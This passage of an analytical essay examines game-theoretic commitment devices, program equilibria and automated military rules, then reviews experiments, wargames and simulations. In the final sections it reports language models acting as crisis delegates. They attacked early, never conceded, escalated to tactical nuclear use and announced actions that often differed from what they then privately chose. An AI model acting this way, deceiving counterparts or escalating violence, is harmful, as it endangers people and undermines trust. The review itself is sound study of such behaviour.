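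Tennenholtz then extended the idea to any game with finitely many actions. The programs set a target for what each player should do and a punishment for each player who departs from it. The punishment holds the offender to their threat point, the lowest payoff that the others can force on someone who responds as well as possible. Any target that gives every player at least their threat point can be an equilibrium.

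In the chicken table used earlier, two states each get 3 if both yield and 0 if both hold firm. If only one holds firm, it gets 4 and its rival gets 1. The threat point is 1, because a state can guarantee itself at least that much by yielding. Two governments could therefore each submit a program that yields to an exact copy of itself and holds firm against anything else. Both would get 3, and a government that submitted a different program to exploit its rival would get at most 1, because the rival's program would hold firm.

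But another program could have State 1 hold firm and State 2 yield, for payoffs of 4 and 1, and this is an equilibrium too. So is the program with the roles reversed. If each government submits the version that favours it, the two texts don't match, so both systems hold firm and each state gets 0.

A match can also fail by accident, since two programs that behave identically but differ by a single comma would punish each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call these equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the opponent's program to see what it does. Such programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave identically.

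Two programs that simulate each other might never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability and otherwise doing what the opponent would do against it. If that probability is 10 per cent, two such programs simulate each other about ten levels deep on average before one cooperates, and every level above then cooperates too. An opponent that always defects gets 4 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.3. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

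### A lottery that neither side can rig

Kalai and colleagues wanted a theorem that covered more outcomes and kept participation voluntary. In their model, two players each choose a commitment device, which picks an action based on the other player's device. Their example is a divorce in which each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, they cooperate.

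Either player can also decline to commit and play the original game instead, in which case the other's device cannot respond to the action the uncommitted player chooses. The theorem is that for any two-player game with finitely many actions, a single set of such voluntary devices can produce every feasible pair of payoffs that gives both players at least their threat points. Theorists call results like this folk theorems, after a similar one about repeated games.

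The theorem covers disputes over something the players can't divide. In one of Kalai and colleagues' games, each player can fight or relinquish. Each gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both relinquish. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. The combined payoff is highest when exactly one fights, but if the same player always fights, the other gets 0 and could get 2 by fighting too. If the players randomise separately, each with the same probability of fighting, the most each can average is about 3.1, by fighting five times in eight. If they could use a shared fair coin to decide who fights, each would average 5.

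The players' devices carry out the coin toss. Each player secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, the devices add the two and drop any whole unit, and the result decides who fights. As long as one player picks at random, the other cannot influence the result. In a simpler version, each player seals a 1 or a 2 in an envelope. If the numbers match, one player gets the disputed item, and if they differ, the other does. The players could also do this in public. Each would announce a large number that is the product of either two or three primes and later reveal its factors. This works provided neither can factor the other's number in the meantime.

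Two rival states could use a lottery to decide who holds firm in a game of chicken. The loser would still have to accept the result, so its system would need to yield without anyone overriding it.

Kalai and colleagues present their devices as mathematical constructions that may not occur naturally. They also acknowledge that the players need to coordinate on one of many equilibria. They compare this to a buyer and seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. The two are fairly likely to do so if they talk beforehand. Rival governments can talk too, but they disagree more about which equilibrium to choose.

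### Making a failed bargain less destructive

Another approach tries to reduce the damage when the two sides fail to agree. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgment it trusts more than its own. Each commission can demand the desert or give it up, with or without an army. If both demand it, they fight a devastating war if they have armies but avoid war if they don't. However, an armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both commissions will choose to arm.

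The parliaments can do better by giving their commissions two instructions, which apply only if the other parliament gives the same ones. The commissions must not raise armies, and they must treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same choice as before, except that unarmed demands have replaced armed ones. They should still agree on who gets the desert if they would have agreed before, and if they would have fought, they now reach a harmless deadlock.

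This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change of instructions that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as under the original ones. The parliaments only have to assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. They don't have to estimate how likely war was.

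In the chicken table, suppose a harmless deadlock is worth 2 to each state. Two delegates who choose at random and both hold firm a quarter of the time would then bring each state 2.5 on average instead of 2. This works only if the delegates act as though deadlock were as bad as war. If they valued it at 2, each would always do better by holding firm, getting 4 rather than 3 if the other yielded and 2 rather than 1 if the other held firm. They would deadlock every time, and each state would get only 2.

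Governments face the same temptation, because one that knows a clash will be harmless has more reason to install a system that always holds firm. Each government therefore has to check that the other's system contains the agreed false valuation and no hidden order to hold firm. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the delegates follow their public instructions and make no further commitments.

Sometimes one side can make such an improvement alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource that one of them manages. If the other robot's owner commits that robot not to steal, the manager can guard the resource less closely, and both owners gain. In general, deciding whether a safe improvement exists is NP-complete under Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumptions, so no known method can do it quickly for every large game. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected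 Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) proved a limit on what programs that renegotiate can guarantee the players.

### Why states may keep their rules hidden

All these arrangements require each side to know the other's rule, and a state may have good reason not to reveal it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives an example in which Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong. If Country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little territory, and a strong Country 2 goes to war. Country 2 could prevent this by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two sites is its weak point. Country 1 would attack if it knew the weak site, but not if it had to guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong site than it would gain by attacking the right one.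 Country 2 may therefore refuse inspection even though refusal leads to war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a system that reveals the information only if the other side's system is already bound not to exploit it. They prove that players with such systems can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them at least what they could expect if the others punished them. They describe this as an upper limit on cooperation and say that existing systems lack the necessary abilities.

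*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for AI agents to make commitments without showing each other their code. Each agent proposes only what it will do in the current round, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. If all commit, they must carry out their proposals; otherwise, each chooses freely. In a prisoner's dilemma, this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium that is better for both players than any other. The method also avoids conflicting conditions, but it relies on the simulated environment to enforce commitments, and states in a crisis have no equivalent enforcer.

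A government might also show its rival one rule and then secretly change it. Economists had argued that secret renegotiation between an owner and a manager removes most of delegation's effect on the rival. Polo and Tedeschi found that it need not remove most of the effect if secret side payments waste some money and larger ones waste more. Owners can then write contracts that would be too expensive to undo. This helps less with machines, because a government can rewrite its own software without making a side payment.

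### Bargaining over which rule to adopt

Even if both sides can see and trust each other's rules, they still have to agree on which rules to use. The Center on Long-Term Risk's model of AI bargaining includes a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if the two disagree. It could share the prize with a program that also demanded half, but it would fight one that insisted on 60 per cent. The model lets agents commit to part of a program early and leave the rest until they know more, and it does not assume that they will reach an equilibrium.

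Transparency can make this contest worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that if AIs can verify each other's decision procedures, aggressive commitments also become more credible, and so more attractive. If a government could prove that its system would cooperate, it could use the same technology to prove that the system would never back down.

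Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, worked out when delegation leaves only one possible outcome. They considered an intermediary, such as a platform or a cartel, that acts for all the players and can punish anyone who leaves. The outcome is unique only if, after suitably rescaling the payoffs, one combination of actions gives a higher total payoff than any other, and each player can secure its payoff from that combination by playing its own part, whatever the others do.

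The prisoner's dilemma fails this test. Each state can guarantee itself 1 by attacking, for a total of 2, while mutual restraint would give them a total of 6. Conditional rules therefore make restraint possible, but they also allow mutual attack and many unequal bargains in between. Under these rules, it no longer follows that both states must lose, but there is no guarantee that both will gain.

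### Restraint through repeated play

Governments could also agree not to install tough rules. Suppose they face the firms' payoffs every year, so that each gets 100 if neither automates and 72 if both do, while a state that automates alone gets 112.5. If they met only once, both would automate. But if they expect to keep meeting, each can promise not to automate as long as the other doesn't, and to automate permanently after any violation.

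Let δ be the discount factor, here the weight on next year's payoff relative to this year's. A government that keeps the agreement gets 100 every year, which is worth 100/(1 − δ) in total. One that breaks it gets 112.5 this year and 72 every year afterwards, which is worth 112.5 + 72δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

100 ≥ 112.5(1 − δ) + 72δ,

which simplifies to 40.5δ ≥ 12.5, or δ ≥ 0.31. Cheating brings an extra 12.5 for one year and then costs 28 a year, so even fairly impatient governments should refrain. The threat to automate afterwards is credible, because once one state has automated, the other gets 72 by following and only 56.25 by holding back.

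Other dilemmas are harder to escape. In chicken with rules that were binding only half the time, each state got 2 if neither automated, 3 if it automated alone and 1.75 if both did. The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.8, because cheating gains a state 1 while the punishment leaves it only 0.25 worse off than if neither had automated.

Both sides also have to expect the relationship to continue. If they know which year will be the last, neither has a reason to refrain from automating in that year. Nothing they do the year before can change that, so they have no reason to refrain in that year either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. A chance that a war will end the relationship, or that a leader will lose office, lowers δ. So does a belief that success in one crisis would settle the dispute permanently.

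*An Economy of AI Agents* reports that independent pricing programs that compete repeatedly have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude. One explanation it cites is that the programs tried too few alternatives. They also learn over very many rounds, which military systems would not have.

### Monitoring and punishment in a dilemma

The threat works only if governments can detect violations. Suppose that each year there is a probability *m* that a state discovers its rival's secret violation. The rule must still influence the rival's leaders, so assume that they react to its behaviour in each crisis without being able to prove that it is automated. Refraining is then worthwhile if

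*m* ≥ 0.45(1 − δ)/δ.

A 5 per cent chance of discovery each year is enough if δ is 0.9, but the chance has to be about 45 per cent if δ is 0.5.

Inspectors may also raise false alarms. With δ at 0.9 and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, an agreement that ended permanently after the first one would be worth an average of about 91 a year instead of 100. A shorter punishment would lose less and could still deter cheating. A single year of mutual automation would lower the cheater's payoff by 28 the following year, or about 25 in present terms, which is more than the 12.5 gained by cheating. But a short punishment is possible only if governments can revoke their rules and restore the agreement afterwards.

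Nuclear treaties offer a model for monitoring, but software is harder to inspect. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. Nobody has a comparable test for AI systems. Researchers have methods for studying how neural networks work internally, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these do not yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept.

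A simple automated rule might be easier to check than a neural network, since its trigger can be a few lines of code. Inspectors would still need to know that the code they read is the code in use, and that no one will replace it after they leave.

### Agreeing who yields in chicken

When perfectly binding rules turn the decision whether to automate into a game of chicken, an agreement can sometimes enforce itself. Suppose the states agree that only State 1 will install a rule, which gives State 1 a payoff of 4 and State 2 a payoff of 1. State 2 would get 0 if it secretly installed its own rule, and State 1 would get 2 if it removed its rule. Neither state gains by breaking the agreement, so neither needs to threaten punishment or search for hidden violations. The difficulty is getting State 2 to accept the lesser role. The states could perhaps exchange roles in another region or assign them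 by lottery.

An agreement that neither will automate is less stable, because each state could raise its payoff from 2 to 4 by breaking it. Threatening to automate in return isn't credible, since the victim would get 0 from a collision but 1 from yielding. The states could instead agree that a violator must remove its rule and yield in every later crisis. Neither state then gains by breaking the agreement if 2 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ, or if δ is at least 2/3. This fails if the violator's rule is irrevocable, because the violator then cannot yield.

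The two situations therefore call for different kinds of diplomacy. In a dilemma, governments need inspections and a believable response to cheating. In chicken, they mainly need to know who has committed to what before either commits further. Fujimoto and Benz discuss confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness rather than limits, and these may work better in chicken than in a dilemma.

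### Where diplomacy stands

In February 2026, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. They considered a non-binding declaration that affirmed human oversight of military AI and called for risk assessments and testing. According to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026), fewer than half of the countries represented signed it. The United States, which had signed earlier declarations, declined, as did China.

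The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". The fear was that a less conscientious enemy would exploit limits on a country's armed forces. The dilemma mainly concerns military strength rather than commitment, but an agreement that guaranteed a working human override would also weaken tough commitments.

Governments have found it easier to call for scrutiny of military AI than to accept limits on it. In late 2025, a UN General Assembly committee voted overwhelmingly for two resolutions on its risks, though the United States and Russia opposed them. The Conversation also reports that countries broadly oppose fully autonomous weapons but can't agree on how to define them. Until they agree on a definition, no government can say for certain what would count as a violation or which acts would be punished.

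## What experiments and wargames have found

The argument so far relies on models in which both sides calculate correctly. Real people may not bind themselves when that is the best choice in a model, or yield when a rival has bound itself. Experimenters have tested parts of the argument separately, mostly in games about money.

### Whether an automated threat makes a rival yield

A tough rule is useful only if the other side is more willing to yield to it than to an ordinary threat. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in Britain by surveying 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024.

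All respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. The warning did not mention nuclear weapons. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether they would support ignoring it. They then answered the same questions about a version in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon. Some read that Putin would decide whether to launch, and others read that Russia's computers would launch automatically if they detected NATO missiles or aircraft. The MPs read both versions of this threat, in random order.

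In the first survey, 56 per cent of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after an explicit threat was ignored, compared with 35 per cent after a vague warning was ignored. Explicit threats also reduced support for defending Estonia with missiles and aircraft. Automation had a less consistent effect, although all three surveys gave some evidence that an automated threat was more credible or more effective than one that left the decision to Putin.

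Automated threats also had a drawback for Russia. Compared with those who heard the vague warning, members of the public who heard an automated threat saw Russia as more dangerous, and they were more willing to spend money on the armed forces and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. A government that wins one crisis with automated threats may therefore face a better-armed rival in the next.

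The respondents had nothing at stake, and they read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real rival would be less sure of that. Only Russia could automate in the surveys, so the results show how people might react to one tough rule, but not whether they would want their own government to adopt another.

A rival might also respond by attacking the system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) in which officers, officials and academics could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command network. Many did, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. A rule that no one can override may give a rival more reason to look for such a weakness, a possibility that the chicken model leaves out.

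### When both bargainers can bind themselves

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) let both sides commit. They recruited 288 students in Jena, Germany, to divide €12 in pairs. A proposer suggested a split, and a responder accepted or refused it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. Each student kept the same role for 16 rounds, with a new partner each round.

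A third of the students played this ordinary game, in which the responder's minimum stayed hidden until the proposer had made an offer. In the second version, the responder could announce a binding minimum before the offer. In the third version, both players could announce binding minimums at the same time, and a pair whose announced minimums added up to more than €12 could not reach a deal.

In theory, a responder who alone can commit should demand €10, because the proposer would get only €2 without a deal. The responder should do the same when both can commit, since the proposer gains nothing by committing. A proposer who stays flexible can see the responder's minimum, offer exactly that amount and keep the rest. These incentives differ from those in the chicken model, where each state gains from a tough rule if its rival has none.

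The students were much less aggressive than the theory predicted. Responders' binding minimums averaged about €6.45, and none demanded €10. Proposers committed even though committing could not benefit them. By the final rounds, almost everyone on both sides demanded €5 or €6. The table compares the two commitment games with the ordinary game, using Chlaß and Miettinen's estimates for the end of the experiment.

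| Who could commit | Change in the chance of agreement | Change in the responder's payoff | Change in the proposer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder only | +21 percentage points | +€2.31 | No significant change |
| Both | +26 percentage points | +€2.42 | No significant change |

When both sides could commit, one side gained and the other did about as well as before. This is evidence against the idea that people will always use a commitment to demand as much as they can.

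The experiment is weaker evidence about whether two states would be safe. In the ordinary game, pairs often failed to agree because proposers had to guess what responders would accept, and a public commitment removed that uncertainty. Governments that already knew each other's limits would not benefit from this. The equal split also gave the students an obvious compromise, but a compromise is harder to find when two states want the same strait. When both students could commit, agreement became about 2 percentage points more likely with each round of practice, but governments cannot rehearse a nuclear crisis 16 times with real consequences.

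Chlaß and Miettinen doubt that a simple dislike of inequality explains the results, because it should have restrained proposers in the ordinary game just as much. Those proposers asked for more than responders did when responders held the equivalent advantage. Two other motives fit better. People may reward someone who could have severely limited their options but chose not to, and they may want both sides to have similar opportunities. Both motives can affect the choice of a rule, so a government might choose a moderate rule even if a machine with no such motives carried it out.

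Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which responders chose both the minimum offer they would accept and the penalty they would pay for abandoning that minimum. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was large enough to hold responders to their minimum, but responders often chose a smaller penalty. In some versions, responders learned whether the proposer had committed, but this did not change their own commitments. In the game of chicken, a state that knows its rival is bound should not bind itself too. If governments behaved like these responders, making rules visible would prevent fewer collisions than the theory suggests.

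### When one side commits itself to cooperate

Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014), in *To Commit or not to Commit?*, tested the opposite kind of commitment, a promise to cooperate whatever the other side does. They were interested in climate negotiations, where a country may cut its emissions first, hoping others will follow.

In one experiment, 360 participants played in pairs. Each player could make a contribution worth 10 to the other, at a net cost to themselves of between 1 and 9. Players knew only their own costs. The first player proposed a deal in which both would contribute and one might also pay the other, and the second accepted or refused. In half the sessions, the experimenters committed the first player to contribute even if the second refused.

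Suppose the second player's cost is 4 and the deal includes no side payment. Normally, the second player gets 6 by accepting, or nothing if the deal fails and neither contributes. But if the first player is committed to contributing, the second can get 10 by refusing and contributing nothing. The first player then has to offer a side payment of more than 4 to make accepting worthwhile.

The table shows how often the pairs agreed.

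| Version of the game | First player not committed | First player committed |
|---|---|---|
| No further choice after a refusal | 72% | 36% |
| Free choice to contribute after a refusal | 55% | 47% |
| Free choice after a refusal, with a chat beforehand | 91% | 73% |

In the first version, agreement was twice as common without the commitment. The difference in the second version was small enough to be due to chance. Committed players could still have reached agreement more often by offering larger payments. In the first version, the theory predicted a payment of 5, but the average offer was only 0.77. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that players who already had to contribute thought it unfair to pay so much more.

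The experimenters imposed a cooperative commitment on only one side, so this experiment does not test what happens when both sides make tough commitments. It still shows why restraint may need a condition, such as the rule in the territorial dispute to mobilise only if the rival did.

The first two versions also offer some support for automatic responses. In the first, when the first player was not committed, a refusal automatically meant that neither player would contribute, and second players turned down 19 per cent of the offers that would have left them better off. In the second, both players could decide for themselves after a refusal, and second players turned down 34 per cent of such offers. Hoffmann and colleagues think some hoped to take advantage of a partner who would contribute anyway. Second players in the first version had no such hope, because both sides understood that the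 response to a refusal was automatic.

Talking also helped, even when promises weren't binding. After a three-minute online chat, committed players reached 109 deals, and in 39 of them the second player accepted less than they would have got by refusing. Without the chat, this happened in only 10 of 70 deals. People may therefore repay restraint, but a government would take a risk by relying on a rival to do so.

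### Sending a person or a machine to bargain

A government that automates also hands the decision to a delegate. In an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), which Chlaß and Miettinen summarise, some players had to use delegates in the take-it-or-leave-it game, and the other side could see the delegates' incentives. Players benefited from using a delegate whether they were proposing or responding.

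That fits Fershtman and Judd's argument that an owner can gain from a delegate whose incentives the rival can see. They also predict that when both owners can choose their delegates' incentives, both will reward aggression and lose profit. Fershtman and Gneezy's game did not include the risk that simultaneous commitments would produce a deadlock, so it could not show both sides losing in that way. A gain from using a delegate also does not establish that people would choose the aggressive contracts in Fershtman and Judd's model.

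There is more direct evidence on people who use machines as delegates, and much of it points towards cooperation. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review experiments in three kinds of game:

- In bargaining games, people behaved more fairly when they acted through an agent they had programmed.
- In public goods games, where members of a group decide how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone, acting through agents increased cooperation.
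- In a collective-risk dilemma, where a group has to reach a shared target or risk a loss, groups succeeded more often when members chose a ready-made agent or programmed their own.

Han and colleagues suggest that an agent works as a commitment because it keeps its owner from changing course mid-game, and that it also limits emotional reactions to what others do. In one experiment, players who could revise their programs still aimed for the target and seemed less affected by a bad first round than people playing for themselves.

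This counts against the idea that using a machine makes people tougher in general. But keeping an agent's owner to a plan is different from forcing a rival to change plans. In the delegation theory, a tough rule helps its owner because the rival sees it before acting and then yields. In the collective-risk dilemma, the players also share a loss they all want to avoid, and a player who programs a generous agent helps the whole group reach the target. Two states that want the same territory share an interest in avoiding war, but each gains directly when the other gives way.

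Even in the cooperative games, delegating decisions to machines did not resolve who would bear the costs. Players in the collective-risk experiments ended up with very unequal gains, which may explain why most said afterwards that they would rather have played the game themselves. A government might likewise object to automation if it expected its system to make most of the concessions.

However, a review of more than 160 studies with computer players found that people act more selfishly when they know they are facing a computer, and may learn to exploit it. Han and colleagues also describe experiments in which people cooperated less with autonomous agents than with other people. A country that replaced cautious leaders with an equally cautious machine might therefore face more pressure from its rival, and so have a reason to make the machine tougher.

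People may also find it easier to behave badly through a machine. In another series of experiments, people were more dishonest when they delegated, and they preferred agents that let them cheat without explicitly ordering it. Those experiments were about lying for gain, but they suggest a possible danger in setting goals for a learning system. Officials who would hesitate to order an attack might accept a setting that overvalues territory and let the system work out what to do.

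### RAND's wargame with thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which all the countries had AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the report's first author, said in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), that in the scenario China was the dominant power in its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it.

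During the conflict, players gave their systems different levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment. This is evidence that people may treat an autonomy setting as a strategic move as well as a way to make weapons work faster, but it does not show that the signal made opponents back down.

The fighting in the game killed people, though Wong's team had wondered whether robots might just destroy one another while nobody cared. Wong said the first deaths "really raised the temperature". The machines escalated in ways the players had not expected and could not manage. RAND concluded that the machines' speed led to inadvertent escalation.

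Mutual commitment could have produced similar events, and one game is not enough to tell the two causes apart. Giving a weapon more autonomy can make it harder to stop and can also leave less time to stop it. If two such weapons start a war, their owners may have deliberately given up control to gain an advantage, or they may have intended to step in and run out of time. Slowing the weapons down might prevent the war if the owners would otherwise run out of time, but it would not help if they had given up control deliberately.

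To tell whether speed or binding rules are the main danger, researchers would need many groups to play the same crisis with fast and slow systems, each in versions that leaders could and could not override. Slow systems that nobody could stop would still cause many wars if binding rules were the main danger. If speed were, slowing the systems would prevent most wars, and fast systems would be dangerous even with an override. Other groups would have to play without autonomous systems to show whether automation made the outcome worse.

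The game's findings on deterrence were also mixed. RAND suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that allies may not see a switch to uncrewed systems as a weaker promise to defend them. The second finding eases the worry raised by Leys's Korean scenario, in which replacing American soldiers with robots made South Korea doubt Washington. RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. A conditional rule can end a crisis only if the system recognises that its rival has begun to give way, so a system that missed those signals could keep fighting under a rule meant to deter.

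### How language models behave as delegates

Governments could also give decisions to AI language models. Experiments with these models give some idea of how they might act in that role, but do not show what governments themselves would choose.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 320 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier. It ran 80 games of each version, and every game in a version used copies of one model.

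| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players, unknown number of rounds | 81.3% |
| Two players, known limit of ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who could exchange messages, unknown number of rounds | 42.5% |

In the first version, nearly all the wars began in the opening round, and both players attacked in about half of them. These delegates often attacked when patient leaders might have kept the peace. When the game had a known length of exactly ten rounds, the models reasoned backwards from the last one, and war always followed. A government that gave such a system a fixed end date for a crisis could therefore make it more aggressive without changing the system's goals.

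The messages reduced the number of wars even though a player could promise peace and then attack. This result and the effect of the chat in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment make automated rules harder to test, because announcing a rule also sends a message. If two sides with visible rules avoid war, the announcement may have helped more than the commitment. A fair test would include players who could announce the same rule but remained free to break it.

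In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intended action and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing, though they sometimes reduced the violence. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of their choices. Threats also seldom worked on them. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included threats and alerts as well as the use of weapons, and after 18 per cent of those at or above the level of tactical nuclear use.

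A delegate that never concedes acts like a rule to hold firm, whether or not its government intended one. If two governments both used such delegates in a game of chicken, they would collide. But Payne's simulation did not test the choice to use them, because the models could not bind themselves in advance and their announcements were often misleading, with actions matching announcements about 70 per cent of the time on average. Every game was also scored as a win for one side, so the simulation did not measure whether both countries would have been better off with different delegates.

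How readily the models escalated depended on the situation. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. Payne cautions that these games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Whatever the cause, opponents that had come to predict restraint were badly wrong. A rival may be unable to predict how an automated system will act from its past behaviour, even if that behaviour has been consistent for years.

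Random accidents also make the results harder to interpret. Payne's program sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. Both times that GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, an accident had pushed an already extreme choice to the top level. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. Counting all three cases as evidence of tough delegates would treat accidents as deliberate choices.

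Payne also questions the idea that credible threats keep the peace. When Claude Sonnet 4 played a copy of itself, each side found the other highly credible, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but their game lasted all 40 turns. The difference may have depended more on what each side believed its rival was committed to than on how firmly it believed this, but each pairing played only one game, so the contrast is only suggestive.

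Toughness means going further than a country's own leaders would, so the most useful comparison is between models and people. Payne reports that in an earlier simulated crisis between the United States and China, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, and that the way researchers described the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. In War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, however, two simulated nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute avoided war, and did so again after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players in both tests set their own agendas, unlike a delegate given a fixed goal that it can reach only if its rival yields.

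### Testing the whole argument

None of these studies had two states choose visible automated rules and compared the results across different kinds of crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* observes that most of the emerging literature on AI and war focuses more on risk and ethics than on bargaining advantages. This focus helps explain why there is more evidence about how machines escalate crises than about why two governments might both want machines that escalate them.

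A laboratory experiment could test the effects of automation without real weapons. Two participants, acting as governments, could each choose a rule from a short list or decide to keep control. Each would see the other's choice, and a computer would carry out the rules. Other pairs would play the same crisis with no rules available. The experimenters could then measure the harm by comparison with what these pairs did, instead of assuming they would reach a particular equilibrium.

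Such an experiment could test the theory's predictions. With the chicken payoffs used earlier and rules that bind half the time, the theory predicts that both participants will install a rule to hold firm and earn less than they would without rules. If the rules always bind, it predicts that a participant who expects the other to install one will keep control and yield. If participants install just as many rules when the rules always bind as when they bind half the time, they are not responding to the risk of collision as the theory assumes.

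The experimenters could then change the payoffs so that pressure from one side makes the other push back harder. Participants should then prefer softer rules, and both should do better than they would with no rules. If they still chose tough rules, the harm would come from misunderstanding the crisis or from a preference for toughness, and explaining the payoffs more clearly might reduce it. A clearer explanation would not help in the chicken game with unreliable rules, because each participant does gain by installing a rule.

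Small payments cannot reproduce the fear of a nuclear war, and students may not choose as ministers would. Repeating the experiment with officials would address only the second problem. Even so, the experiment could show whether people recognise when a tough rule will make a rival yield or push back. A survey about a single automated threat cannot show this.
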